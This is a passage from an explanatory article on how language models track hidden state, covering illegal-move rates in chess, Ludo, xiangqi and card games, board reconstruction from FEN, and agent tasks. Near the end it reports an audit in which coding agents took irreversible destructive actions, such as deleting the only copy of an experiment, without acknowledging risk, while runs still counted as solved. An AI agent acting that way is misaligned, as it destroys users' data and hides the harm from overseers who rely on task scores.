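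The argument is less convincing as an explanation of the errors on strange boards. Applying the same rules can take more work when pieces stand on open lines and kings have no shelter. In one example, White was in check, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning proposed moves that ignored the check. An unusual FEN may also be harder to read, because the model's tokenizer may split the text into unfamiliar tokens. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and regard it as another form of dependence on familiar patterns, but it would be a problem with reading the board rather than with knowing the rules.

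The researchers suggest a follow-up using rare but reachable positions with as much material and as many legal moves as the common ones. Asking each model to list the pieces before moving would also separate errors in reading the position from errors in applying the rules. Without such controls, the results show that how often a model moves legally depends strongly on the kind of position, but they don't show which step fails.

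### One rule in Ludo, and a card game with a list

Chess has many rules, so a single illegal-move rate doesn't show which of them lead to errors. Ludo is a simpler game in which each player rolls a die to race four pieces around a track. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) gave six models the rules, the roll and the positions of all the pieces, and asked which piece to move. It did not list the legal choices or allow a second attempt.

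Across 11 types of position, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose an illegal piece less than 1% of the time. The average was 4% for Qwen-Plus, 8% for Llama 4 Scout, 10% for Gemma 3 12B and 39% for Qwen2.5-7B. These averages conceal very different patterns:

| Type of position | Qwen-Plus | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A roll that would carry a piece past the finish | 43% | 55% | 8% |
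| A blocked piece | 3% | 28% | 13% |
| A possible capture | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| A piece about to enter the home path | 0% | 65% | 13% |
| A six that gives an extra turn | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of Qwen-Plus's errors involved the rule that a piece must reach the finish by an exact roll. It probably misapplied this rule or did the arithmetic wrong. A general failure to follow the board is unlikely, because the prompt gave the piece positions and Qwen-Plus made no illegal choices in most other categories. Llama 4 Scout's average error rate is only twice as high, but its errors are spread across many types of position.

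Qwen2.5-7B's 39% error rate also depends on the choice of positions. The model made no errors in the three categories where the roll was always a six and the choice was between bringing out a new piece and moving an existing one. In the other eight categories, its error rate averaged 54%. A benchmark with more positions like those in the first three categories would have given the same model a much lower error rate.

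Illegal-move rates in Ludo are also hard to compare with those in chess because a Ludo player has only four pieces. In any position with a legal move, a model that picked a piece at random would choose one that can legally move at least a quarter of the time.

By contrast, illegal moves were very rare in tests on Exploding Kittens, a card game in which players try not to draw a losing card and cannot see each other's hands. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) included the legal moves in every prompt. Gemma-4-31B chose an illegal move 21 times in 135,319 decisions, or 0.016%, and Qwen3-30B never did. There were no retries, and every reply was readable.

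These are the lowest rates in any of the tests, but the models only had to choose from a list. The rates are almost no evidence of how well the models understood the game. Qwen3-30B won exactly half its games against a player that moved at random. It used the game's strongest tactic in only 0.6% of its attacks, compared with 31.9% for agents trained on the game, although its prompt explained the rule in full.

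### A 10% rate as evidence of a lost state

The invalid rate of about 10% in the FLUX experiment cannot by itself show that the three language models lost track of the game, which is what Alaswad and colleagues conclude. The models saw the current row of numbers on every turn, and badly formatted replies also counted as invalid.

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the three, had the highest invalid rates: 14% in one role and 12% in the other. GPT-4o had 9% and 10%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 8% and 5%. If the models were losing track of the state, one would expect written-out reasoning to help. Trouble with the reply format would explain this ranking better, since DeepSeek-R1 also failed often in *LLM CHESS* and GPT-4o did not. With just three models, this evidence is suggestive at most.

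The best evidence that a model has lost track of the state would be moves on cells that no longer exist. Alaswad and colleagues saw such moves after the row got shorter, but they do not say how many. Even these moves could have other causes. For example, a model that numbers the cells from one when the program numbers them from zero would sometimes name a cell beyond the end of the row.

They also report that invalid moves became more common later in the game, and attribute this to growing errors in the models' internal state. But careless answers also become more likely to be invalid as the row shrinks. If a model picked one of the five original cells at random, its move would always be valid at the start, but would be invalid 40% of the time once only three cells remained. In *Game Arena*, errors also became more common later in games, even though the models saw the position on every turn.

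The comparison with their trained agent is also unequal. They point out that a system with an explicit model of the game cannot make an invalid move, because it can check each move against the current state. A harness can give a language model the same protection by listing the valid moves, as in the card game, without changing anything inside the model.

The scoring is also unclear. The 10% seems to be a share of games, which would mean that an invalid move could end a game. But according to the description of the experiment, a random legal move replaced every invalid one, so play should have continued until someone won.

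A better experiment would count malformed replies, moves to nonexistent cells and other errors separately. It could then compare three versions of the game: one that shows only the moves played, one that shows the current row, and one that also lists the valid moves.

### The published rates side by side

The next table lists the main results. They cannot be ranked against each other because the tests differ in what the models saw, how many attempts they had and what counted as an error.

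| Study | Date of test or publication | Model | What the model saw | Retries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Each LLM is given the same 1000 chess puzzles to solve* | March 2024 | gpt-4-turbo-preview | Puzzle as FEN | One result per puzzle | 16.3% of answers illegal |
| *Each LLM is given the same 1000 chess puzzles to solve* | March 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo | Puzzle as FEN | One result per puzzle | 68.3% of answers illegal |
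| Pinhata | August 2025 | Kimi k2 | Position | Three | Four of four games forfeited |
| Pleiss and colleagues | Autumn 2025 | GPT-4o | FEN | None | 41.5% of answers illegal |
| Pleiss and colleagues | Autumn 2025 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | FEN | None | 33.8% of answers illegal |
| *LLM CHESS* | December 2025 | 29 non-reasoning models | Board and legal moves on request | Up to three attempts per step | 71.9% of games ended by failures |
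| *LLM CHESS* | December 2025 | 15 reasoning models | Board and legal moves on request | Up to three attempts per step | 24.4% of games ended by failures |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | 2026 | Best Gemini 3 model | FEN and all earlier moves | Three | Fewer than 0.2 retries per game |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2 | FEN and all earlier moves | Three | More than five retries per game |
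| Pleiss and colleagues | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | FEN | None | 20.0% of answers illegal |
| Pleiss and colleagues | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | FEN | None | 30.4% of answers illegal |
| Alaswad and colleagues | May 2026 | Three models, FLUX | Current row and rules | None | 9.7% invalid, apparently of games |
| Jain and Kumar | 2026 | Six models, Ludo | Position and rules | None | Under 1% to 39% of choices illegal |
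| Ananda Kumar | 2026 | Gemma-4-31B, card game | Own cards, public information and legal moves | None | 0.016% of choices illegal |

Three of these studies tested GPT-4o, with very different results. It gave illegal answers in 41.5% of the positions from Pleiss and colleagues, had invalid rates of 9% and 10% in FLUX, and lost none of its 30 games in *LLM CHESS* through failures. The model versions may have differed slightly, but the tests differed more. One asked for a single answer without a list of legal moves, while another offered both a list and retries.

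Averages within a study can also mislead. Gemini 3 Flash's 20.0% illegal-move rate is the average of 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6%, and would fall sharply if the test contained fewer positions with randomly placed pieces. No single figure from that experiment estimates how often the model would make an illegal move in a normal game.

Some measures combine different kinds of error. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) tests models on chess puzzles and uses a "sanity" score, the share of replies that contain a legal move. A reply fails if the program cannot find a valid move in it, so a formatting mistake lowers the score as much as an illegal capture does.

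The public leaderboard for *LLM CHESS* ranks models by playing strength. It uses "game duration", which measures how well a model keeps to the required commands, only to break ties in rating. A high rank is therefore not a direct measure of legal play.

Nearly all the models in the table were given the position or could request it. The exception is the card game, where part of the state was hidden but the legal moves were shown. The table therefore does not show how well a model works out a chess position from the moves alone. *Game Arena* included the earlier moves, but the FEN was enough to find almost any legal move. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the figures are not a guide to the best models at the end of 2026.

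### Newer models and more reasoning

Changes over time are easier to judge within a single study. On the 1,500 positions from Pleiss and colleagues, the share of illegal answers fell from 74.7% for GPT-3.5 to 41.5% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The researchers note that the second improvement was much smaller than the first, with a relative fall of about 18% compared with 44%.

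This slowdown depends on keeping GPT-5's reasoning to a minimum. The older models had no reasoning setting, so this makes the comparison fairer in one sense, but it leaves out one of the main differences between the generations. When Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, it made far fewer illegal moves.

Their scores for move quality give an upper limit on the rate. Each answer received a loss between 0 and 1,000 points, and every illegal answer counted as 1,000. If r is the share of illegal answers, the average loss must be at least 1,000r, so

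r ≤ average loss / 1,000

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss was 11.7 in common openings, about 72 in positions after random moves (inferred from the overall results), and 298.8 with randomly placed pieces. At most 1.2%, 7.2% and 29.9% of its answers, respectively, could therefore have been illegal, or about 12.8% overall. The true rates are probably lower, because poor legal moves also add to the loss.

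This comparison is the clearest evidence that reasoning reduces illegal moves, because the model and the positions stayed the same. *LLM CHESS* also compares reasoning and non-reasoning models, but its evidence is weaker because those models also differ in size, age and training. The improvement took more computation, with GPT-5 using about 3,400 tokens per common opening and 17,000 per position with randomly placed pieces.

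On boards with randomly placed pieces, at least 70% of GPT-5's answers were illegal with minimal reasoning, but no more than 30% were with moderate reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning may mainly help models retrieve what they already know, because each extra token brought a smaller relative improvement in unfamiliar positions. That is hard to reconcile with the drop in illegal moves, since the random boards almost certainly did not appear in GPT-5's training data and it could not have recalled a stored answer to each one. It may have used the extra reasoning to list the pieces, notice checks and reject its first ideas.

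Further training can also reduce illegal moves, though it does not necessarily make play stronger. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tests four versions of a chess-trained language model on the same 100 positions. The first version, trained only by imitation, gave all its answers in the required format, but 62% of its moves were illegal, so formatting problems cannot explain the errors. It also wrongly announced checkmate 28 times.

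Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, reduced the share of illegal moves to 48% in a version that wrote out its reasoning. The share was 39% in a version trained to reason in its activations instead of in text. False announcements of checkmate disappeared in both. With only 100 positions, the difference between 48% and 39% could be partly chance, but the improvement over the first version is larger. All four versions found the best move only 9% or 10% of the time.

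## Asking a language model to report the position

Outsiders cannot train probes on the activations of many general-purpose models, but they can ask these models where the pieces are. A reported board is more direct evidence of state tracking than a legal move, because a model can often find a legal move while knowing only part of the position. However, a model that knows the position may still make mistakes when writing it down.

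### Writing the board after a list of moves

In the simplest design, the model receives the moves of a game and writes the FEN of the final position, and a program compares this with the correct FEN. Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark, from May 2025, works this way. According to *ChessQA*, it scores exact matches and highlights failures over long games. The model gives only the final position, whereas Walker and Lyons's networks had to give the position after every half-move. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show when the model lost track, unless the tester also tries shorter versions of the same game.

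Exact-match scores can make a model's boards look worse than they are. If a model gets each square right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴).

Liu and colleagues found much lower scores in the "blindfold" part of ChessArena, where the model receives the moves as a conversation and never sees the board. They asked two reasoning models to reconstruct 100 positions from a set that averaged 47 exchanges, or about 94 half-moves. DeepSeek-R1 got 5% exactly right and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking got 1%.

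The models rarely produced a perfect record, but these scores don't measure how much of the board they got wrong. If errors on each square were independent, a model that got 95% of squares right would reconstruct only about 4% of boards exactly. Many answers also had the wrong move number, which hardly affects which moves are legal. Doubao often got stuck repeating itself, in one case listing the same two knight moves over and over, so some failures may come from runaway repetition rather than from losing track of the board. A square-by-square comparison would separate these cases.

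### Scoring a board by the moves it allows

Counting squares treats every error alike. A board with one king missing has 63 of 64 squares right, or 98%, and its FEN may differ from the true one by a single character, but the position makes no sense. *Tracking World States with Language Models* gives this example and proposes comparing the moves that the two positions allow. Let A(S) be the set of all legal sequences of m moves from the true position S, and A(R) the same set for the reported position R. Then

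precision = |A(S) ∩ A(R)| / |A(R)|

recall = |A(S) ∩ A(R)| / |A(S)|

Precision falls when the reported board allows moves that are really illegal. Recall falls when it rules out moves that are really legal.

Take the position after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 d6 4.d4, where Black has 28 legal moves, and sequences of one move (m = 1). Three possible errors in a report would score as follows:

| Error in the report | Squares right | Precision | Recall |
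|---|---|---|---|
| Black's pawn on d7 instead of d6 | 62 of 64 | 20/31 = 65% | 20/28 = 71% |
| White's pawn on h3 instead of h2 | 62 of 64 | 28/28 = 100% | 28/28 = 100% |
| White to move instead of Black | 64 of 64 | 0% | 0% |

The misplaced d-pawn changes many of Black's legal replies. The misplaced h-pawn affects none of them, so it lowers the score only at m = 2, when White can no longer play h2h3. The last error is one wrong letter in the FEN, but it leaves the reported and true positions with no legal moves in common.

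The study used m = 4. There are too many four-move sequences to list, so a program picks four random legal moves in a row from the reported position and checks whether the sequence is also legal from the true one. Longer sequences make the score much stricter. If every move had the same 65% chance of being legal as in the d-pawn example, only 17% of four-move sequences would pass.

The researchers gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 Lichess games in PGN, in five groups cut off at lengths between 5 and 50 moves, and asked for the resulting position in FEN. Average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If every move in a sequence were equally likely to be legal, these scores would mean that the chance of each move being legal fell from 88% to 35%. The researchers also report that the chance of a legal next move stays near one, which is hard to reconcile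 with the score for long games.

Overall, ranking the answers by precision gave much the same order as ranking them by edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to correct a FEN. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.69, but it fell in longer games and almost disappeared in the longest. The choice of measure therefore matters most in the longest games, where the model does worst. The results also depend on the prompt, and asking for intermediate steps might have improved them considerably.

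### Separate questions about pieces, moves and tactics

A model may give a wrong FEN because it tracks the position poorly or because it handles the notation poorly. *ChessQA* separates some of these skills with 3,500 questions of 50 kinds, each giving the position as a FEN. The 1,100 "structural" questions are closest to state tracking. Some ask for a list of all the pieces, the pieces giving check or the squares where a piece can capture. Others ask for every legal move for one piece or for the whole side. Three kinds give a FEN and up to 15 half-moves and ask for the resulting FEN.

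The remaining questions cover tactical patterns such as pins and forks, the best move in a puzzle, a chess program's evaluation, and the comment that best fits a position. A list counts only if it is complete, so a model that lists 27 of 28 legal moves scores zero on that question.

GPT-5 with reasoning answered 79.3% of all questions correctly. It got 97% of the structural questions right but only 40% of those that asked it to choose among five evaluations, where guessing would get 20%. Even if all its structural errors were on the 300 questions about updating a FEN, it got about 89% of those right. GPT-5 can therefore usually update a position correctly after up to 15 half-moves. This is easier than reconstructing a whole game, though, because the prompt includes the starting board.

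Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.7 percentage points across the models tested with and without it. GPT-5 gained 35.3 points, DeepSeek V3.1 gained 16.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 10.1.

Adding a list of the pieces to the prompts also raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. The list directly answers one kind of question, but those questions make up less than 3% of the test, so they cannot explain most of the gain. The models were probably misreading some FENs. A tester who supplies a FEN and gets an illegal move therefore cannot assume that the model read the position correctly.

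### Turned boards and impossible positions

A model that works from the position should give equivalent positions the same score. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* by asking six models to score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If neither side has castling rights, a left-right mirror image of a position is equivalent to the original. A 180-degree rotation is also equivalent if there are no pawns, which move in only one direction. The researchers counted two scores as consistent if they differed by at most 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight.

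All six models failed on rotation, with consistent scores for between 1.6% and 10.6% of the 500 pairs, depending on the model. On mirror images, DeepSeek Chat was consistent in 76.0% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 73.2%. When the researchers replaced the FEN with a list of every piece, GPT-5.1 was consistent 97.4% of the time, so it read ordinary FENs from early in the game about as well as plain lists.

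The models were instructed to give no score for an illegal position and to explain why. These explanations are more useful for studying state than the scores. Across the six models, 1,367 answers on rotated positions had no score, and 1,324 of those described the position as illegal or impossible. In 818 cases the model wrote that one side had more than one king, as in "White has two kings (on d1 and e1)", although every rotated position had exactly one king of each colour.

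These models were misreading the board as well as evaluating it badly. A FEN usually starts with Black's pieces and ends with White's, and rotation reverses this. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models depend on the usual order. The positions were strange even before rotation, because the researchers had removed all the pawns from randomly played games. But they produced only 355 missing scores before rotation, so their strangeness explains only part of the failure.

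The study also gave each model 500 impossible positions, such as boards with two white kings, no black king or a white pawn on the first row. The next table compares how often each model rejected these positions with how often it gave no score for at least one position in a legal rotation pair. The second column is calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Impossible positions rejected | Legal rotation pairs with a missing score |
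|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | about 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 36% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% | 69% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 42% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because a model has two chances to withhold a score on each pair, and some of Gemini's and Kimi's missing scores came from failed calls. Still, a high rejection rate is weak evidence that a model recognizes impossible positions if it also rejects many legal ones. Grok had no failed calls, yet it withheld a score on more of the legal pairs than of the impossible positions.

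Gemini was the only model that reasoned before answering, which may explain its 96.0%, but GPT-5.1 reached 90.0% without reasoning. A model can also detect many of these violations without reconstructing the board, since two white kings appear in a FEN as two capital K's. Gemini was less successful at evaluating positions. In positions with a single legal move, 297 of its 437 numerical answers implied a forced checkmate, although Stockfish found none at the depth used.

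### Finding the best move on a given board

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether models can find the best move, which is harder than reading the board or moving legally. It gives them 100 new positions as FENs, each with one best move. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best frontier model scored below 40%. Five human players rated from 1700 to 2400 each tried 20 of the puzzles. The two best scored 75% and the weakest 40%. The puzzles they tried were somewhat harder than average; as of October 2026, the models scored 5.4 points lower on them than on the whole set.

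The launch figure covers models from a year ago and may understate even their performance. An audit found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budgets without submitting a move. In October 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark, which allows a million tokens per puzzle and prompts the model for an immediate answer if it runs out. Scores stayed broadly similar for the models Epoch could rerun.

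A wrong answer on this test can be a legal but weaker move, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model misread the board. In a separate puzzle test by Liu and colleagues, adding a list of legal moves did not help the stronger models, so finding legal moves was evidently not their main problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14.0% of the puzzles with the list and 19.9% without it, and o3 solved 55.6% with it and 58.6% without it.

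### When the board and the move disagree

A report and a move from the same position are more informative together than apart:

| | Legal move | Illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Right board | Consistent with tracking the board and applying the rules | Trouble deriving the legal moves, choosing one or writing it |
| Wrong board | Luck, a local cue, or an error that doesn't affect this move | Trouble tracking the board, or trouble reporting it as well as finding a move |

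Liu and colleagues gave the same models several related tasks, but did not match reports to moves in this way. In 200 questions, each model was given a FEN and had to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. Some of these questions asked about empty squares or pieces of the wrong side. Each model also had to choose moves in 1,000 positions without a list of legal ones, once with the FEN and once with only the game's moves.

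| Model | Piece named correctly | Listed moves that were legal | Chosen moves legal, board shown | Chosen moves legal, board hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 99.2% | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 100% | 99.9% | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 89.3% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.0% | 87.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
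| Qwen3-235B | 80.5% | 50.7% | 64.2% | 75.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 could read a board and list a piece's moves almost perfectly, so its sharp drop in performance when the board was hidden suggests that it had trouble reconstructing the position. Even with the board shown, 17.5% of the moves it chose were illegal. In those cases it seems to have known the position but still chosen an illegal move, which suggests a fault in searching the whole board for a move or in choosing one. The reply format probably didn't cause these errors, because all of its choices were legal when the prompt also listed the legal moves.

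With the board hidden, DeepSeek-R1 moved legally 44.6% of the time, although it could write the exact FEN for only 5% of positions. If the 100 reconstructed positions were typical, roughly nine in ten of its legal moves came from positions it could not report exactly. Some of those reports may have had only a harmless error, such as a wrong move number.

Hiding the board did not reduce the share of legal moves for GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, which answered without extended reasoning. Claude and Qwen did clearly better without the board. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen mostly based their answers on the last move in the conversation. In one game, GPT-4.1 played f1h3 and then h3e6, moving the same piece again. This shortcut requires only a clear path and the piece's location, which is in the text. Liu and colleagues think Claude reconstructed the board, so the shortcut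 may not explain its result.

Adding the game record (PGN) to the board position (FEN) raised GPT-4.1's share of legal moves from 68.4% to 75.4%, although the FEN already contained nearly everything needed to determine legality.

### Whether the reported board is the one used in play

A model asked for a FEN may replay the game from the beginning, which it might never do when choosing a move. A correct report would then make the model seem better at tracking the board during play than it is. *Tracking World States with Language Models* treats a failed report as inconclusive but a correct one as strong evidence of an internal model of the game. I think even a correct report is ambiguous for a reasoning model, because the model can work out the position in its written reasoning after being asked.

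In the blindfold test, DeepSeek-R1's illegal moves came later than its legal ones, after an average of 112 messages compared with 72. The same was true of o3, with averages of 129 and 88. For GPT-4.1, both averages were 94. These results fit the view that reasoning models choose moves from a board they rebuild in writing, which gets harder as the game gets longer, while GPT-4.1 relies on cues that don't depend on length.

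Later positions do not seem to be harder in themselves. Across ChessArena's games, where most models were shown the board, the illegal-move rate fell from 5.4% in the first 40 moves to under 2% after move 80. But weaker models may have forfeited before then, which would lower the later rate.

Asking a model for a written record of the game can also change how it plays. *sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two games against a chatbot. In the first, the chatbot attempted illegal moves from move 19 onwards. In the second, the player told it to repeat all the moves so far on every turn, and it made no illegal moves in a 28-move game. Two games are weak evidence, especially since the new prompt also told the chatbot to use the chess engine Stockfish. But if repeating the moves did help, a tester who asks for the board before each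 move may see better play than the model would otherwise produce.

A cleaner test would ask for a move in one copy of the conversation and for the board in another. It would then check whether moves that are illegal in the actual game are legal on the reported boards. Balogh and Jelasity made a similar check with probed boards in small chess models.

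## From illegal moves to hidden-state errors in agentic tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by giving commands to other software, such as a terminal, a database or a calendar. Its commands change files and records, so it has to keep track of a state that is mostly out of view, much like a model that plays chess from a list of moves. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

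| Game | Agent task |
|---|---|
| Position on the board | Files, database records, installed packages or inventory |
| Move | Command or tool call |
| Legal-move set | Commands that the environment would accept now |
| Illegal move | Rejected command |
| Referee | The harness and the software behind it |
| List of moves | Transcript of commands and results |

In some agentic tasks, hidden state changes much as it does in Othello. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated software project that an agent has to repair by installing the right packages. Installing one package can upgrade, downgrade or remove others not named in the command, just as an Othello move recolours discs not named in the move list.

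The biggest difference is that the rules of chess determine whether each move is legal, whereas an operating system enforces only a few conditions, such as that a file must exist before anyone can copy it. The operating system accepts many commands that ruin the task.

### One outdated belief, two commands

Suppose an agent copies a data file into an archive folder. A scheduled clean-up program then empties the archive. The agent's transcript doesn't record this, so the agent still assumes there are two copies.

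```
Step 4     cp data.csv archive/data.csv     a second copy now exists
           (a clean-up program empties archive/)
Step 31a   cmp data.csv archive/data.csv    error: no such file
Step 31b   rm data.csv                      succeeds; the last copy is gone
```

If the agent compares the two files at step 31, it gets an error and can find out that the archive is empty. If it instead deletes the original to save space, the command succeeds and the data are lost. The agent has the same outdated belief in both cases, but a count of rejected commands would include only the harmless comparison.

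To put this more generally, let b be the state that the agent assumes and s the true state. W(b) and W(s) are the commands that the environment would accept in each. An agent that applies the rules correctly chooses from W(b), so the environment rejects its command only if the command belongs to

W(b) \ W(s)

which contains the commands that would work in the assumed state but not in the true one. In the earlier chess example with one misplaced pawn, 11 of the 31 apparent moves were in this set. In the archive example, the set contains only commands that need the missing copy.

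An agent can also wrongly assume that the environment forbids something. It then never tries the action, and there is nothing to reject.

Some environments hide state errors by adjusting invalid commands instead of rejecting them. In a trading simulation by Xu and colleagues, if an agent tries to sell more shares than it owns, the simulation sells all the agent's shares. Suppose the agent owns 30 shares but assumes it has 80, and wants to keep 30. It orders a sale of 50 and ends up with none. Only the holdings shown on the next turn reveal the mistake.

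*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss in a recorded run. An agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. The paper's audit of 2,518 runs found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. In 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. Only between 3 and 14 of the solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, but neither the final score nor a count of rejected commands would have revealed these actions.

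### Whether an error message prevents repetition

When the environment does reject a command, the harness usually adds the command and an error message to the transcript and asks the model to try again. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the failed action. It tested eight small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) on Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Most of the failed moves were slightly altered versions of a correct move, so that every model faced the same failures.

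Gumaan's main measure is the corrective gain:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

Here π(a | C) is the probability that the model gives to the failed move a after transcript C, and o is the error message. A positive gain means that the record made the failed move less likely, as intended. The average gain was −1.38 nats (natural-log units) per token, so the record made each token in the failed move about four times as likely (e^1.38) on a geometric average. The failed move was the model's top choice in 23% of cases, up from 12%.

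To separate copying from meaning, Gumaan replaced the error message with the neutral reply "Move received." The failed move still became more likely, by 1.34 nats per token. Using the error message instead added 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, so on average the increase came almost entirely from the move's presence in the transcript.

The average depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B, which had a gain of −5.45. Without it, the average would be about −0.70. Llama-3.2-1B had a positive gain of 0.66. The gain also varied with the type of failure. It was −1.61 for illegal moves, but only −0.39, which is not clearly different from zero, for legal moves that allowed an immediate loss or made the puzzle unsolvable.

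The most important factor was how likely the move had been before the attempt:

| Earlier probability of the failed move | Corrective gain per token | Top choice before the attempt | Top choice after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | −2.62 | 0% | 22% |
| Above 30% | +1.68 | 91% | 38% |

For agents, the bottom row is more relevant than the average. An agent usually picks a move because it assigns that move a high probability, but nearly half of the shared test moves had a probability below 1% before the attempt. When Gumaan used failing moves that the models ranked highly, the gain was +1.34. The record of a failure therefore usually makes a model less likely to repeat its own mistake, but not by enough. The failed move was still the top choice in 32% of these cases, compared with 66% before the attempt.

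Some of this pattern is built into the measure, because the earlier probability is part of the gain. Comparing kinds of record avoids this problem. After an ordinary record, which includes the move, a move that had been one nat more likely beforehand was only 0.18 nats more likely afterward. After a description of the failure that left out the move, it was 0.75 nats more likely. Writing out the move therefore seems to override much of the model's earlier preference, good or bad.

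The tendency to copy appears before a model learns to follow instructions. Gumaan tested OLMo 2 1B, whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. The gain was −0.52 in the base model and −0.12 after training on preferences between answers. These results come from one small model family, so other training methods may have different effects.

### Remedies for repeated failures

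In tests on three of the models, telling the model not to repeat failed moves had almost no effect. Quoting the move again in the error message made repetition more likely, as did recording the same failure twice. Replacing the failed move with a description removed 76% of the unwanted increase on average across all eight models. But when the model had strongly preferred the failed move, that move remained its top choice in 60% of cases with the description, compared with 38% with the ordinary record.

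Gumaan also had two of the models play whole games against a random opponent, always using the model's most probable output. The table shows how many failed moves exactly repeated an earlier failed move.

| What the harness did after a failure | Exact repeats |
|---|---|
| Kept the move and the error message | 72% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed moves | 71% |
| Replaced the move with a description | 75% |
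| Deleted the attempt from the transcript | 94% |
| Kept the record and blocked moves that had failed | 3% |

Deleting the attempt did worst because the model then receives the same input again and has the same top choice. With random sampling it would sometimes choose differently, so this result is weaker evidence against deleting attempts in general.

Blocking failed moves almost eliminated exact repeats, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79% because the models replaced one illegal move with another. The models were too weak for this test to show much about competent agents, but it does show why fewer repeats don't necessarily mean better state tracking.

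A block would also need to end when the state changes. A programming agent often runs the same test command before and after a repair, and the second run may succeed because of the repair.

### Rejected moves in Chinese chess

Larger models also produce long runs of rejected moves. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduced XiangqiBench, a test based on xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Twelve models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, played 119 endgames against a strong program, all of which they could win by forced checkmate. Each model played every endgame three times in each of two settings. One setting showed the board and legal moves on every turn. The other, restricted setting showed the board once and then reported only the moves, captures and remaining material.

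In the restricted setting, rejected moves made up 33.3% of all commands in failed games and 6.7% in successful ones. The share in failed games was already 29.1% in the first quarter, so the errors did not come mainly from gradually losing track of the position.

Gumaan cites these figures as an example of models that get stuck repeating rejected moves, but Chai and colleagues counted all rejected moves, not just exact repeats. They also found that models differed sharply in how often they recovered. In the restricted setting, the four models with the most wins (the three named above and Qwen 3.7 Max) made a legal move within three further actions after 88% to 96% of rejections, without a list of legal moves. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 did so less than 5% of the time. The average for all twelve models was 38.9%, but without those two it would be about 58%.

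The restricted setting's instructions also mistakenly described the standard opening position of xiangqi, although the first message showed the actual endgame. Of the 3,304 moves that the harness rejected on the first turn, 70.5% would have been legal only in the standard opening. In the other setting, whose instructions lacked this description, the figure was 2.6%. Many of the illegal moves therefore seem to come from relying on the wrong position in the instructions instead of the correct board in the first message. An agent could similarly rely on outdated documentation about a folder even after seeing the folder's actual contents.

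Chai and colleagues then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with corrected instructions on positions that each model had won at least once. They varied whether the board and legal moves appeared on every turn and whether the model had commands to view the board, list legal moves and try out a line of play.

| Available to the model | Gemini: moves rejected | Gemini: games won | GPT-5.5: moves rejected | GPT-5.5: games won |
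|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board every turn and commands | 1.7% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 39.7% |
| Board every turn only | 0.7% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 25.4% |
| Commands only | 4.0% | 35.0% | 2.0% | 34.9% |
| Neither | 6.9% | 41.7% | 3.6% | 38.1% |

With neither form of help, both models still made few illegal moves. In the original restricted setting they had won only 20.0% and 9.5% of games from these positions, so something other than the missing board caused most of the poor performance there. The false description of the opening is a likely cause, although the feedback also differed.

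The table also shows that a lower rate of illegal moves did not guarantee more wins. Gemini had its lowest rate of rejected moves in the row where it won the fewest games. Each win percentage comes from only about 60 games, so small differences mean little.

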